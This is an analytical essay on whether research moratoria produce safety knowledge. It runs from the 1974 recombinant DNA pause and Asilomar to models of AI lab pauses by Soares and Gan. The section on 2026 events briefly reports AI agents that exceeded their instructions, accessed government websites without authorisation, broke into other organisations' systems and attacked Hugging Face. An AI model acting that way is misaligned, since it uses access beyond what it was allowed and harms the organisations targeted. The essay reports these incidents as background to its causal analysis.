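# Did the Pause Produce the Safety Knowledge? Separating Paused Time from Attention, Money and Research Already Under Way

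## What it means to credit a pause with safety knowledge

Scientists, companies and governments have several times stopped a line of technical work because they feared what it might lead to. A moratorium, or pause, is an agreed or imposed stop on a defined kind of work. People who favour pauses often argue that stopping gives researchers time to learn how large a danger is and how to reduce it, and they cite historical examples as evidence.

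A common precedent is recombinant DNA, genetic material that biologists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, called on scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with it until somebody had assessed the hazards. They complied, and the following February an international conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Twenty years later two of the organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done millions of experiments without incident.

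Some people claim, with varying strength, that the moratorium made genetic engineering safe. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society concludes that the stop was unprecedented but worked. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* is more careful and gives most of the credit to the rules that followed. It says that the moratorium slowed progress briefly and that a standard set of rules then helped the work go forward safely.

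Safety knowledge here means findings, methods or tools that show how large a hazard is or reduce it. The moratorium could have produced evidence that the risk was small, and methods of containment in case it was not. It could not literally have made the research safe if the feared dangers were probably close to non-existent, as Grace (2015) concluded in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The weakened bacteria that biologists developed for these experiments count as safety knowledge because they were supposed to die outside a laboratory, though Grace notes that they proved hardier than people believed at the time. Rules and institutions do not count, since a committee can write a strict rule while knowing very little. This is more or less what happened at Asilomar, where Berg and Singer concede that the conference had few data to go on.

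### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that biologists owe what they learned about the safety of recombinant DNA to the moratorium could mean three things. It could mean that without the moratorium nobody would have done the research, that somebody would have done it later, or that the findings would have arrived at about the same time but with the risky experiments further along. On the third reading, the moratorium let the safety work finish first.

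Testing each of these claims takes different evidence. A critic can refute the claim that nobody would have done the research by finding people who were already doing it, or who had the money and the intention to do it. Testing the claim that the research would have come later takes dates, plus some reason to think the pause changed them. The dates of safety findings can't test the claim about order, because under that claim they would have been the same without the pause. The critic has to ask instead how far the hazardous work would have got.

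Each claim compares what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the pause, everything else being equal. It is hard to hold everything else equal, because the pause was not requested alone. The National Academies' *Safety Regulations* reports that the 1974 committee asked for the stop together with an international conference and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research, to draw up guidelines. It got all three, so it is hard to know whether the conference would have happened if the committee's letter had not asked for the stop.

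We can easily imagine the letter with only its other two requests, but it is harder to say how the conference would have gone if everyone's experiments had still been running. Scientists with important work on hold have a good reason to attend and reach a decision. Berg and Singer write that one goal of the moratorium was to provide time for the conference, which suggests that the moratorium was useful to the conference but not that it was indispensable.

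### What else arrives with a stop

Two kinds of entanglement come up again and again in these cases, and statisticians have names for them.

A confounder is something that caused both the pause and the safety research. Say a pan catches fire on a family's stove. They eat cold food for a week, and during that week they buy a smoke alarm. A neighbour who saw the cold meals and the new alarm, but didn't know about the fire, might conclude that giving up cooking leads people to buy smoke alarms. In the history of hazardous research, an accident or a frightening result can be the confounder. It stops the work, and it also brings in money and people who would have come whether or not the work stopped.

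A mediator is something the pause caused that then produced the knowledge. Suppose a town closes a bridge for a week and, because there is no traffic on it, sends an engineer to look under the deck. She finds a crack. The closure deserves credit for the discovery, even though the engineer made it, because she would not have been there without the closure.

Anyone who wants to know what a pause achieved should remove the effect of a confounder, or the pause gets credit that belongs to the accident. They should keep the effect of a mediator, because it is part of what the pause achieved. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a stop, followed by new knowledge and somebody who was paid to produce it. They differ in whether that person would have been at work without the stop. If the town had booked the engineer months earlier for that very week, the closure had nothing to do with her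 finding the crack. It still kept lorries off the bridge until she had found it, but that only supports the claim about order.

Even when a pause works through a true mediator, its total effect can differ from the effect of paused time alone. Paused time is the delay in the hazardous work itself, as distinct from the attention, money or staff that came with the pause. The total effect of closing the bridge includes the engineer's work, but the town could have paid the same engineer to come at night with the bridge open. The effect of paused time is only what the absence of traffic achieved. A government or company deciding whether to stop something needs to know both effects, because if the engineer did all the good, sending engineers without a closure would be cheaper.

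### Counting by date and counting by stage

The claim about order is the one people most often overlook, and simple arithmetic can illustrate it. Suppose safety research on a technology yields 10 findings a year, and a dangerous step, such as a new class of experiment, is three years away. The field then pauses the hazardous work for one year while safety research continues at the same rate.

The calendar measure is the safety knowledge held on a given date, and in this example the pause does not change it. Researchers have 10 findings after one year, 20 after two and 30 after three, with or without the pause. The milestone measure is the safety knowledge held when the hazardous work reaches a given stage, whatever the date. The pause raises this measure because it moves the dangerous step from the end of year three to the end of year four, when researchers have 40 findings instead of 30.

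All 40 findings would have been made on the same dates without the pause, so "it would have happened anyway" is a good objection to the claim that the pause sped up research. It is not an objection to the claim that the pause put ten more findings ahead of the dangerous step, because the pause did that by delaying the step.

The example assumes that findings keep coming at the same rate during the pause and that the step really moves by a year. Either assumption could be wrong, so both vary in the table, which covers a one-year pause at the start of the period.

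| What happens | Findings after three years | When the step comes | Findings in hand at the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 30 | Year 3 | 30 |
| Research stays at 10 a year; step moves by a year | 30 | Year 4 | 40 |
| Research stays at 10 a year; step moves by six months | 30 | Year 3.5 | 35 |
| Research drops to 5 a year during the pause; step moves by a year | 25 | Year 4 | 35 |
| Research drops to 5 a year during the pause; step moves by six months | 25 | Year 3.5 | 30 |
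| Research rises to 15 a year during the pause; step moves by a year | 35 | Year 4 | 45 |

More generally, suppose safety research normally yields *r* findings a year but *p* a year during a pause, and a pause of *L* years delays the dangerous step by *d* years. The pause then adds *r* × *d* − (*r* − *p*) × *L* findings by the time of that step. This gain is zero when the share of the pause that becomes real delay, *d*/*L*, equals the share of research output lost during the pause, (*r* − *p*)/*r*. If a pause cuts safety researchers' output by 40 per cent, more than 40 per cent of its length must become real delay for them to reach the dangerous step better informed than they would have been without it.

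A pause could slow safety research, mainly because that research may need the work that has stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 review of a debate about pausing AI, makes the point that alignment research, the effort to get AI systems to behave as people intend, goes better with advanced models to experiment on. Something similar held for recombinant DNA. Berg and Singer describe the authorities relaxing the rules as knowledge about the modified organisms accumulated, and that knowledge would have been hard to gain if nobody had been allowed to make them.

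The other assumption concerns the effective delay, which is how much later the hazardous step happens because of the pause. This delay can be far shorter than the pause's stated length. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months. Astral Codex Ten reports a common objection that the companies would need more than six months to prepare before training their next big models anyway, so the pause would delay nothing. A related worry is that computer hardware keeps improving during a pause, so companies jump ahead when it ends. In the example above, developers who made up the whole lost year would still take the hazardous step at the end of year three, with 30 findings available.

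The last row of the table is the most likely to mislead, because 45 findings against 30 look like a gain of 15 from the pause. Suppose the extra five came from new staff who could have been hired without a pause. With the staff and no pause, there would have been 35 findings at the step, so the paused time accounts for ten of the 15. The other five are due to the pause if it brought in the staff, but not if an accident did. In either case, they are not due to the paused time.

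A count of findings is also a crude measure. Ten more papers on a hazard that turns out to be imaginary are worth less than one paper that reveals a real hazard, and thirty findings may already be enough. The arithmetic illustrates the kind of claim being made but is not evidence that the claim is true of any actual pause.

### Why it matters now, and the cases

AI companies have begun to justify delays by the safety work the delays will allow. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a milestone claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how much of the safety work would have happened anyway, and on whether the delay postpones the dangerous step at all.

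Some proposals would end the pause only when the milestone is reached. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a worldwide halt to frontier AI development that would end when the field has "justified confidence" that development can resume without catastrophe, perhaps after decades. If such a halt held, the research would by definition come before further frontier development, but it would remain uncertain whether the research would ever justify that confidence.

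Actual stops have been more modest. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. This delay depends on both a date and a milestone. It will last at least six weeks, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei will extend it if progress on safety by January does not satisfy him.

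Much else was happening at Anthropic. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The announcement came after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed, between July and September, that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

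| Case | What stopped | For how long | What else changed around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Certain experiments, such as putting viral genes or genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria | July 1974 to February 1975 for most of them | An international conference; a new NIH advisory committee; guidelines in 1976 |
| Open letter on AI, 2023 | Nothing: a call for a moratorium | Six months requested | Public debate about whether and when to pause |
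| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most advanced models | No end date; until it has additional safeguards | Disclosures about its agents' conduct; release of the model GPT-6.1 Astra held back |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | More than 100 staff moved to safety work; new high-security computing clusters; general release of new frontier models paused; months of incidents across the industry |

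The third column gives stated lengths, which may differ from the effective delays. Nobody outside the two companies can yet say what their effective delays are. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the effective delay could be close to zero.

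The factors in the last column need to be sorted carefully into confounders and mediators. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but in his September essay he gave an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face as one of two reasons why the industry should slow down. It is therefore hard to rule out the incidents as a cause of both the delay and the safety work. The staff transfers are ambiguous too. Postponing pretraining may have freed people to move, which would make the transfers a mediator. Or perhaps Anthropic's management decided on more safety work and then on the delay, and would have moved the staff anyway. Dozens of staff had moved earlier, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

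## How time, money and attention each produce knowledge

A company that postpones a training run and moves staff to safety work could gain more safety knowledge from either change. The delay gives researchers more time before the next dangerous step, and the extra staff let more work go on at once. New money works much like new staff, because it mostly pays for people and equipment. Public attention can bring in money and staff, and can also change which problems researchers choose.

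Some research takes time however many people work on it, so a government can't always replace a year of delay by paying more researchers. Suppose a biologist wants a strain of bacteria that can't survive outside the laboratory. She leaves a candidate in soil for six months, checks whether it has died out, and uses what she learned to design the next one. If she needs three rounds, the work takes 18 months, and hiring assistants won't shorten it. This is serial research, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

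Parallel research is work that people can split up. If the biologist only wanted to know which of 60 existing strains die in soil, 60 laboratories could test one each and finish in six months. Most projects combine parallel work with work that has to be done in sequence. Sixty laboratories might shorten the search for a new strain, because if they all tried different candidates in the first round, one might be good enough. Extra people can reduce the number of rounds, but each soil test still takes six months.

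### Twice the researchers, less than twice the progress

Even when people can split the work, doubling their number usually produces less than twice the results. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, a study of how much an economy should spend on research, Jones and Williams (1999) modelled the flow of new designs as proportional to *R*^λ, where *R* is research spending and λ is above 0 and at most 1. Doubling the spending doubles the flow if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5.

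They call the shortfall the "stepping on toes" effect and attribute it to duplication. Two researchers may independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or several firms may race for one patent. Since the loss comes from people working at the same time, a field can avoid some of it by taking longer. With λ at 0.5, ten researchers could double a year's output by working a second year, for a total of 20 person-years, or by hiring 30 colleagues and finishing in one year, for a total of 40.

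Evidence from whole economies also suggests that more research effort does not reliably bring faster progress. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts "scale effects", the prediction that growth speeds up as an economy puts more resources into research. Duplicated research could explain this, but so could new ideas getting harder to find, which Jones and Williams allow for separately in their model.

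The 0.5 is only for illustration, and λ could well be different for safety research. Safety researchers have less reason to race for patents than printer manufacturers do, but they can still duplicate each other's work by accident. Whatever the value of λ, enough money can always make up for lost time in this model, though it may take a great deal.

### Soares's case for serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks no amount of money would be enough for AI alignment. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) argues against researchers who speed up AI a little to get more alignment work done. He offers a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four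 pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers have just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years leaves them with 24, so they fail, even if the faster progress somehow gets all 900 person-years of parallel work done.

We can run the same arithmetic in reverse for a pause. If AGI is 24 years away, a pause that delays it by two years makes success possible. A six-month delay doesn't, because the long pieces still don't finish. If AGI is 40 years away, there is already enough time without a pause. The value of a month of delay to serial research therefore varies, since most delays would help very little and a few would make success possible.

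Soares made up the numbers and says his real picture is more complicated. His important claim is that much of the necessary work is serial. He thinks observing how current systems behave is fairly parallel, since many people can do it at once, but work that needs the right concepts is more serial. In the worst case, a new generation of researchers has to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone can replace it. He sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics.

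A commenter on Soares's post objected that his examples all come from theoretical work, which is unusually serial. The commenter argued that engineering is much more parallel, citing how fast technology advances in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody does, an enormous number of engineers may be able to work on it.

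Both could be right about different stages of the same project. Paused time may be more valuable than money until a field has a workable approach, and less valuable afterwards. It is hard to tell which stage a field is in. The commenter who brought up engineering also pointed out that knowing where to put researchers may depend on the results of parallel work.

### Researchers and systems instead of years

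Some critics of pausing AI think the number of alignment researchers, and the quality of the systems they can study, matter more than how many years they have. One participant in an online debate about AI regulation would generally prefer ten million researchers for 30 years to ten researchers for 3,000 years. The first option supplies 10,000 times as much labour, so someone could reasonably choose it while still believing that years matter a great deal.

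The same critic has a better example, a one-year halt to semiconductor production in 2003. The halt would mainly have moved everything back by a year, including AI. It would have produced almost no additional alignment research, because very few people were working on the problem and they had nothing like a modern AI system to study.

How much an early pause achieves seems to depend on what makes researchers join the field. If they join because AI systems have become impressive or frightening, delaying the systems also delays the researchers, and by any given stage of AI development the field will have done about as much work as it would have anyway. If they join at a rate that doesn't depend on AI progress, say because universities are slowly training more of them, a delay allows more of them to join before the dangerous systems arrive. In either case, a theorist already working in 2003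 on one of Soares's 25-year pieces would have gained a year.

### Gan's model of a 12-month pause

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) expresses these disagreements in a mathematical model of one AI laboratory during a period of very rapid progress. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes the lab's capability as *F*, which is 0 when AI can fully automate software engineering and 1 when AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

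The lab divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, research to make its models more capable, and safety research. Gan writes these shares, which add up to 1, as *i*, *x* and *s*. The usual shares are 45 per cent for customers, 50 per cent for capability research and 5 per cent for safety. Total compute doubles every six months.

The lab's stock of safety knowledge is *S*, which starts at 0. Gan measures it by how much it reduces the hazard, meaning the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, given that it hasn't happened yet:

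hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

Here h(*F*) is the danger of running a model of capability *F*, which continues for as long as the model is in use. The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model, where Ḟ is the speed at which capability rises and k(*F*) is the danger per unit of capability gained. During a pause Ḟ is zero, so only the danger of running the existing model remains.

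Safety knowledge, *S*, multiplies both dangers by e^(−*S*), where e is about 2.718. With no safety knowledge, this factor is 1. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves both dangers, and adding another 0.69 halves them again. In the basic version of the model, knowledge never goes out of date, so what the lab learns today protects every later AI model equally well.

Each month *S* grows by σ × y(*s*). The safety yield, σ, is how much the lab learns in a month at its usual safety share. Gan's fitted value is 0.0861, which removes about 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The learning multiplier, y(*s*), is how much faster or slower the lab learns when it changes that share:

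y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s/s₀)^α

The usual safety share, *s*₀, is 0.05. The parameter ψ is the part of the lab's usual learning that needs no dedicated compute, which might include what the lab learns by observing models already in use. The parameter α determines how well extra compute turns into extra learning, and any value below 1 means diminishing returns. Gan sets both ψ and α to 0.5.

Suppose the lab stops capability research for 12 months. If safety research keeps its usual 5 per cent of compute, *s*/*s*₀ and y are both 1. *S* rises by 12 × 0.0861, or 1.03, and e^(−1.03) is 0.36. Later hazards therefore fall to 36 per cent of what they would have been, provided the lab then does exactly what it would have done without the pause, but a year later.

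The lab could instead give safety research the 50 per cent of compute that capability research was using. The safety share becomes 55 per cent, 11 times the usual, and y is 0.5 + 0.5 × √11, or 2.16. *S* rises by 2.23 and later hazards fall to about 11 per cent. If the lab sends all its compute to customers, *s* is 0 and y is 0.5, so *S* rises by 0.52 and later hazards fall to about 60 per cent.

| Use of compute during the 12 months | y | Rise in *S* | Later hazard, compared with no pause | *S* after 12 months, compared with no pause |
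|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to customers | 0.5 | 0.52 | 60% | 0.52 lower |
| Usual 5% to safety | 1 | 1.03 | 36% | The same |
| Usual 5% plus freed 50% to safety | 2.16 | 2.23 | 11% | 1.20 higher |
| All to safety | 2.74 | 2.83 | 6% | 1.79 higher |

All four pauses last a year, so the differences between them come entirely from what the lab does with its compute. Moving the freed compute to safety research cuts the later hazard from 36 per cent to 11 per cent, a reduction due to the reallocation rather than the time.

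At the usual safety share, the lab learns exactly as much in 12 months as it would have without a pause. It benefits only because it learns this before building the stronger models. If the lab only serves customers during the pause, it knows less at the end of the year than it otherwise would have. Each later model is still safer, because the lab has had an extra year of slow learning by the time it builds that model.

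Compute can only partly replace time in this model. Even if the lab puts everything it has into safety research, it needs 2.9 months to halve the hazard once. This limits what money can achieve quickly, though it isn't quite Soares's point, since no step in Gan's model has to wait for an earlier one.

The table also depends on the lab not catching up. Its compute quadruples during a 12-month pause, so to stay a full year behind its old schedule, it must resume capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it goes back to half, Gan's catch-up formula puts the final milestone at about month 23 instead of month 30, so the pause effectively delays it by only about five months. At the usual safety share, the lab then reaches that milestone with 0.45 more safety knowledge, which reduces the danger of running the final model to 64 per cent, instead of 36 per cent, of what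 it would have been.

Catching up after the pause has a benefit in Gan's scenario, because the lab spends less time at each dangerous level. Gan finds that even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, provided that moving faster does not make each step riskier. A pause could therefore reduce risk without producing any safety knowledge.

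### Where the numbers come from

The figure of 36 per cent is an input to Gan's model rather than a result. He started from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the probability of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development goes at full speed, and at about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed that this second regime was equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share and no growth in compute. He then solved for the yield that would make the two equivalent.

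The calculation uses cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75 per cent corresponds to 1.386 and 40 per cent to 0.511. Waiting for 12 months with the existing model adds 0.018, which leaves 0.493 for the period after the pause. That is 36 per cent of 1.386, and it requires a yield of 0.0861 a month. The first calculation in the table only converts the forecasters' judgment back into a percentage.

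Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, as Gan acknowledges. If it is half as productive as he assumes, a pause with the usual safety share reduces later hazards to 60 per cent instead of 36. With the freed compute, it reduces them to 33 per cent instead of 11.

The values of ψ and α are assumptions too. They make no difference at the usual share, where y is always 1, but they determine how much the lab gains from moving compute. If ψ were 0.9, so that nearly all the usual learning needed no dedicated compute, the freed compute would reduce later hazards only from 36 per cent to 28 per cent. If α were 0.25, it would reduce them to 23 per cent. The model is useful for seeing how time and reallocation combine, but we can't use it to determine which matters more in a real laboratory.

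### If safety research needs better systems

Many people doubt that a month of safety research is worth the same whatever systems researchers have to study, as this section has assumed so far. One commenter on Soares's post gives the example of interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside AI systems. Researchers can't make sense of the features that a simple network learns from pictures of handwritten digits, but they can mostly make sense of those in a larger network trained on ordinary photographs. If interpretability is serial research, some of it could not have started until somebody had built the larger network.

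In Gan's model, σ therefore rises with *F*. In the extreme case, researchers can learn nothing from the current system, so σ is zero for now. A 12-month pause then adds no knowledge and leaves the existing model running for another year. If the lab afterwards follows its old path, the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 per cent to 75.7 per cent. If σ is a third of the fitted value, a pause at the usual safety share reduces later hazards to 71 per cent.

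To test whether a lab should wait for better systems before it pauses, Gan compared start dates for a 12-month pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research. Starting immediately was best, whether the yield stayed constant or tripled by the end of the 18 months. With a constant yield, an immediate pause cut the probability of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points, to 15 per cent. The lab would have learned more from a later pause when the yield rose, but too much of the danger would have passed without protection.

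The best time to start the pause changes when early knowledge also goes out of date. Gan considered a case in which the yield triples and half of what the lab knows at the start is useless by the end. In that case, the best time to start is just after month 9. Waiting until then cuts the probability by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at once, so even here waiting adds only 3.1 points.

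Gan's test favours early pauses, though. He raised the yield of later research but kept the initial yield at its fitted value, and sceptics of early pauses usually think research on current systems yields less than that.

A lab can also wait too long to pause. Three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months, when the systems are most capable and so perhaps most informative. With a constant yield and the usual safety share, a pause that starts after about month 16 increases the risk, because the existing model is by then dangerous to keep running and little future hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

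### Total and direct effects

As with the closed bridge, the total effect of a pause includes whatever its extra money or staff achieve. Its direct effect is what the paused time would add if money and staff were the same as without the pause. For the lab that gives its freed compute to safety research, the pause has added 2.23 to its safety knowledge by the time it builds any later model. The direct effect of an extra year at the usual rate is 1.03 of that, and the compute adds the other 1.20.

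Whether the pause deserves credit for the 1.20 depends on why the lab moved the compute. If the lab moved it because capability research had stopped, the pause deserves the credit, but paused time itself does not. The same is true of outside money. Suppose the lab keeps its own shares unchanged, and a donor pays for enough extra safety research to make learning 2.16 times as fast for a year. If the pause attracted the donor, it deserves credit for the full 2.23. If the donor was responding to a frightening accident and would have paid without the pause, the pause deserves credit only for the 1.03 that comes from the extra year.

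How long the money lasts also matters. Suppose the accident has persuaded the donor to keep funding the lab until the final milestone, whether or not there is a pause. A pause then gives the lab an extra year at the faster rate, and paused time alone adds 2.23. So funding can make a pause add more knowledge even when the pause did not bring in the funding. It would be a mistake to divide the credit by assuming that every funded finding would have come in time without the pause.

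A lab might also have produced the knowledge without pausing. In Gan's model, the lab could skip the pause and raise safety's share of compute from 5 per cent to about 27 per cent for the whole 18 months, taking the extra compute from customers. It would reach the final milestone on its original schedule, knowing as much about safety as if it had paused for a year at the usual share. Customers would have about half as much compute as usual. If Soares is right about how serial the work is, no increase in the share would make up for the lost time, because the 25-year pieces he describes would still take 25 years.

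## Evidence from dates: short pauses and safety work that came later

Gan had to assume how quickly a laboratory learns during a pause. For past pauses, we can look up what researchers learned and when. For each safety result, we can compare the dates of the pause with the dates when somebody thought of the work, when somebody agreed to pay for it, when it began and when the results came out.

Suppose several children get ear infections, and a town closes its swimming pool for July. In September an inspector reports that the water had too little chlorine. If she took her samples in May, the closure didn't contribute to her finding, even though she published it afterwards. If she took them in July, the closure may have helped. If she took them in August, after the pool had reopened, she didn't need the closure to get them, though she may have used a sampling tap that plumbers fitted while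 the pool was empty.

Dates can therefore rule out a pause as the cause of a result, but they can't prove that it was the cause. Even if the inspector came in July, she may have come because of the ear infections, and she could have filled her bottles just as easily while people were swimming. Ruling out a pause by date also has a small exception, since researchers who see a pause coming may hurry to finish their work, and the pause then affects results that came before it.

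Publication dates are the easiest dates to find and the least informative. A biologist who starts an experiment in the last month of a pause may not publish it for two years. The pauses in research on recombinant DNA, pig transplants and bird flu each lasted about a year or less, which is shorter than many experiments. Few projects could have begun and ended within them, so a lack of such projects is only weak evidence that the pauses were useless.

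### What biologists knew before the letter

Worry about recombinant DNA began three years before the letter of July 1974. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg to object to an experiment planned in Berg's laboratory. The experiment could have put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put off that part of the work in the autumn. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg also asked Pollack to help organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses.

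About 100 scientists attended the conference in January 1973, also at Asilomar. They reviewed the evidence that known viruses cause cancer in people and found no proven case. They also considered an accident in which several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, a virus carried by some of the monkey kidney cells used to grow the vaccine. The available information suggested no change in how often these people got cancer or in which kinds they got, although confidence would require a fuller survey.

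This was useful safety knowledge, and it came 18 months before the moratorium. Fredrickson quotes Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, as saying that people left the conference less concerned about laboratory viruses causing cancer. But the conference didn't discuss recombinant DNA, so it left open whether a virus's genes might become more dangerous inside a bacterium.

### Seven months without certain experiments

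The moratorium covered two kinds of experiment. Both used carriers such as plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Biologists agreed not to make new plasmids that would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. They also agreed not to join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. Berg's committee announced the request on 18 July 1974, and the Asilomar conference ended the moratorium on 27 February 1975, a little over seven months later.

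The most relevant data from this period concerned *E. coli* K-12, the strain laboratories around the world used. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson and a colleague presented experiments showing that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. If so, a dangerous gene inside K-12 would probably stay there. These experiments did not require recombinant DNA, so the moratorium neither prevented the work nor made it possible.

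The letter may have prompted Anderson's experiments. He disliked it, and the version in *Nature* was missing a word, which made it look as if the committee wanted to ban his own long-running research. But if the letter did prompt him, it did so by attracting his attention, and he could have done the same experiments without a pause in everyone else's.

His evidence did not settle the matter. A working group at Asilomar had also calculated how unlikely K-12 was to become harmful, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb this. Similar reasoning did not persuade them until 1977. More time at the conference might have helped, and so might other kinds of experts. Ray Thornton, who later chaired NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA, told a meeting reported by the National Academies that the molecular biologists had no immunologists or epidemiologists to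 help them assess the dangers.

The conference produced, or at least revived, one important technical idea. On the second afternoon the biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on biological containment, which means designing bacteria and viruses that can't survive outside the laboratory. The idea wasn't new, but now it had the attention of a roomful of scientists who wanted to get back to work. Specialists in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, stayed up that night and had designed a safer one on paper by morning. In the history *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot, an NIH official, calls biological containment a major advance resulting from the conference.

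### Weakened bacteria and the Falmouth meeting

The best-known weakened bacterium was χ1776, a version of K-12 built by Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama. Curtiss had responded to the letter by stopping his own work on new plasmids and sending hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum about the risks. In May 1975, after the moratorium had ended, NIH's advisory committee discussed a programme to pay for safer strains. NIH approved χ1776 in 1976.

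According to Talbot, scientists weakened K-12 by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile acids, and dependent on nutrients that are plentiful in the laboratory but scarce in nature. Such strains had to be weak enough that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine.

The dates are consistent with the moratorium having contributed to χ1776. The idea gained support in the moratorium's last three days, and the money and most of the work came afterward. The moratorium might have helped by giving biologists who couldn't do their experiments a good reason to develop a bacterium that would let them. χ1776 is the clearest link between the moratorium and later safety work in the history of recombinant DNA.

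Still, the pause may not have been necessary. From 1976, NIH required weakened strains for some of the experiments it funded, which gave biologists the same reason to develop them. NIH could have imposed that requirement without a pause.

In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. The seven-month moratorium can't have been essential to a conclusion reached 28 months after it ended, particularly as some of the evidence had been presented at Asilomar. The meeting mattered because it convinced people, and Talbot lists it among the steps that led NIH to relax its rules in December 1978.

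### The polyoma experiment

Pollack had asked whether a tumour virus might infect an animal by way of its gut bacteria, and neither χ1776 nor the Falmouth meeting directly answered that question. To find out, NIH planned to copy the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, give the bacteria to mice, and see whether the mice became infected. Polyoma was a good choice because mice catch it easily and nobody had linked it to human disease. Time's *Doomsday*, a 1977 article on the dangers of genetic engineering, called experiments of this type the "worst case".

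*Mack v. Califano* (Smith, 1978), a federal judge's ruling on an attempt to stop the experiment, describes elaborate precautions. The laboratory, at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had P4 containment, the strictest of NIH's four levels. Staff had to change clothes on the way in and out. They handled all recombinant material in sealed cabinets and sterilised it before removing it. The bacteria were a weakened K-12 strain that would die without chemicals found only in a laboratory.

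An NIH team led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe published the results in 1979. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some preparations with two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end did infect mice when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself. Putting a tumour virus's genes into *E. coli* therefore seemed to make those genes less dangerous.

The moratorium had barred this kind of experiment because it required joining the DNA of a tumour virus to a plasmid or a phage. According to Fredrickson, one of the working groups at Asilomar was painfully aware that the experiments that looked too hazardous to allow were the ones that would eventually have to show how hazardous they were. This type of safety research produced nothing during the moratorium. If a pause stops safety research completely, it has to delay the dangerous step by at least its own length, or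 it leaves less time for that research than there would have been without a pause.

The moratorium alone probably didn't delay the polyoma experiment by much. A similar experiment with a plant virus offers a rough comparison. In *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, Szeto, Hamer and colleagues (1977) copied the virus's DNA into *E. coli* and found that the resulting plasmid did not infect test plants. The moratorium covered only animal viruses, so it would have allowed this work in 1974, but the results came out in April 1977. Biologists had only just learned to make recombinant DNA in 1974, and they may not have been ready to do either experiment that year.

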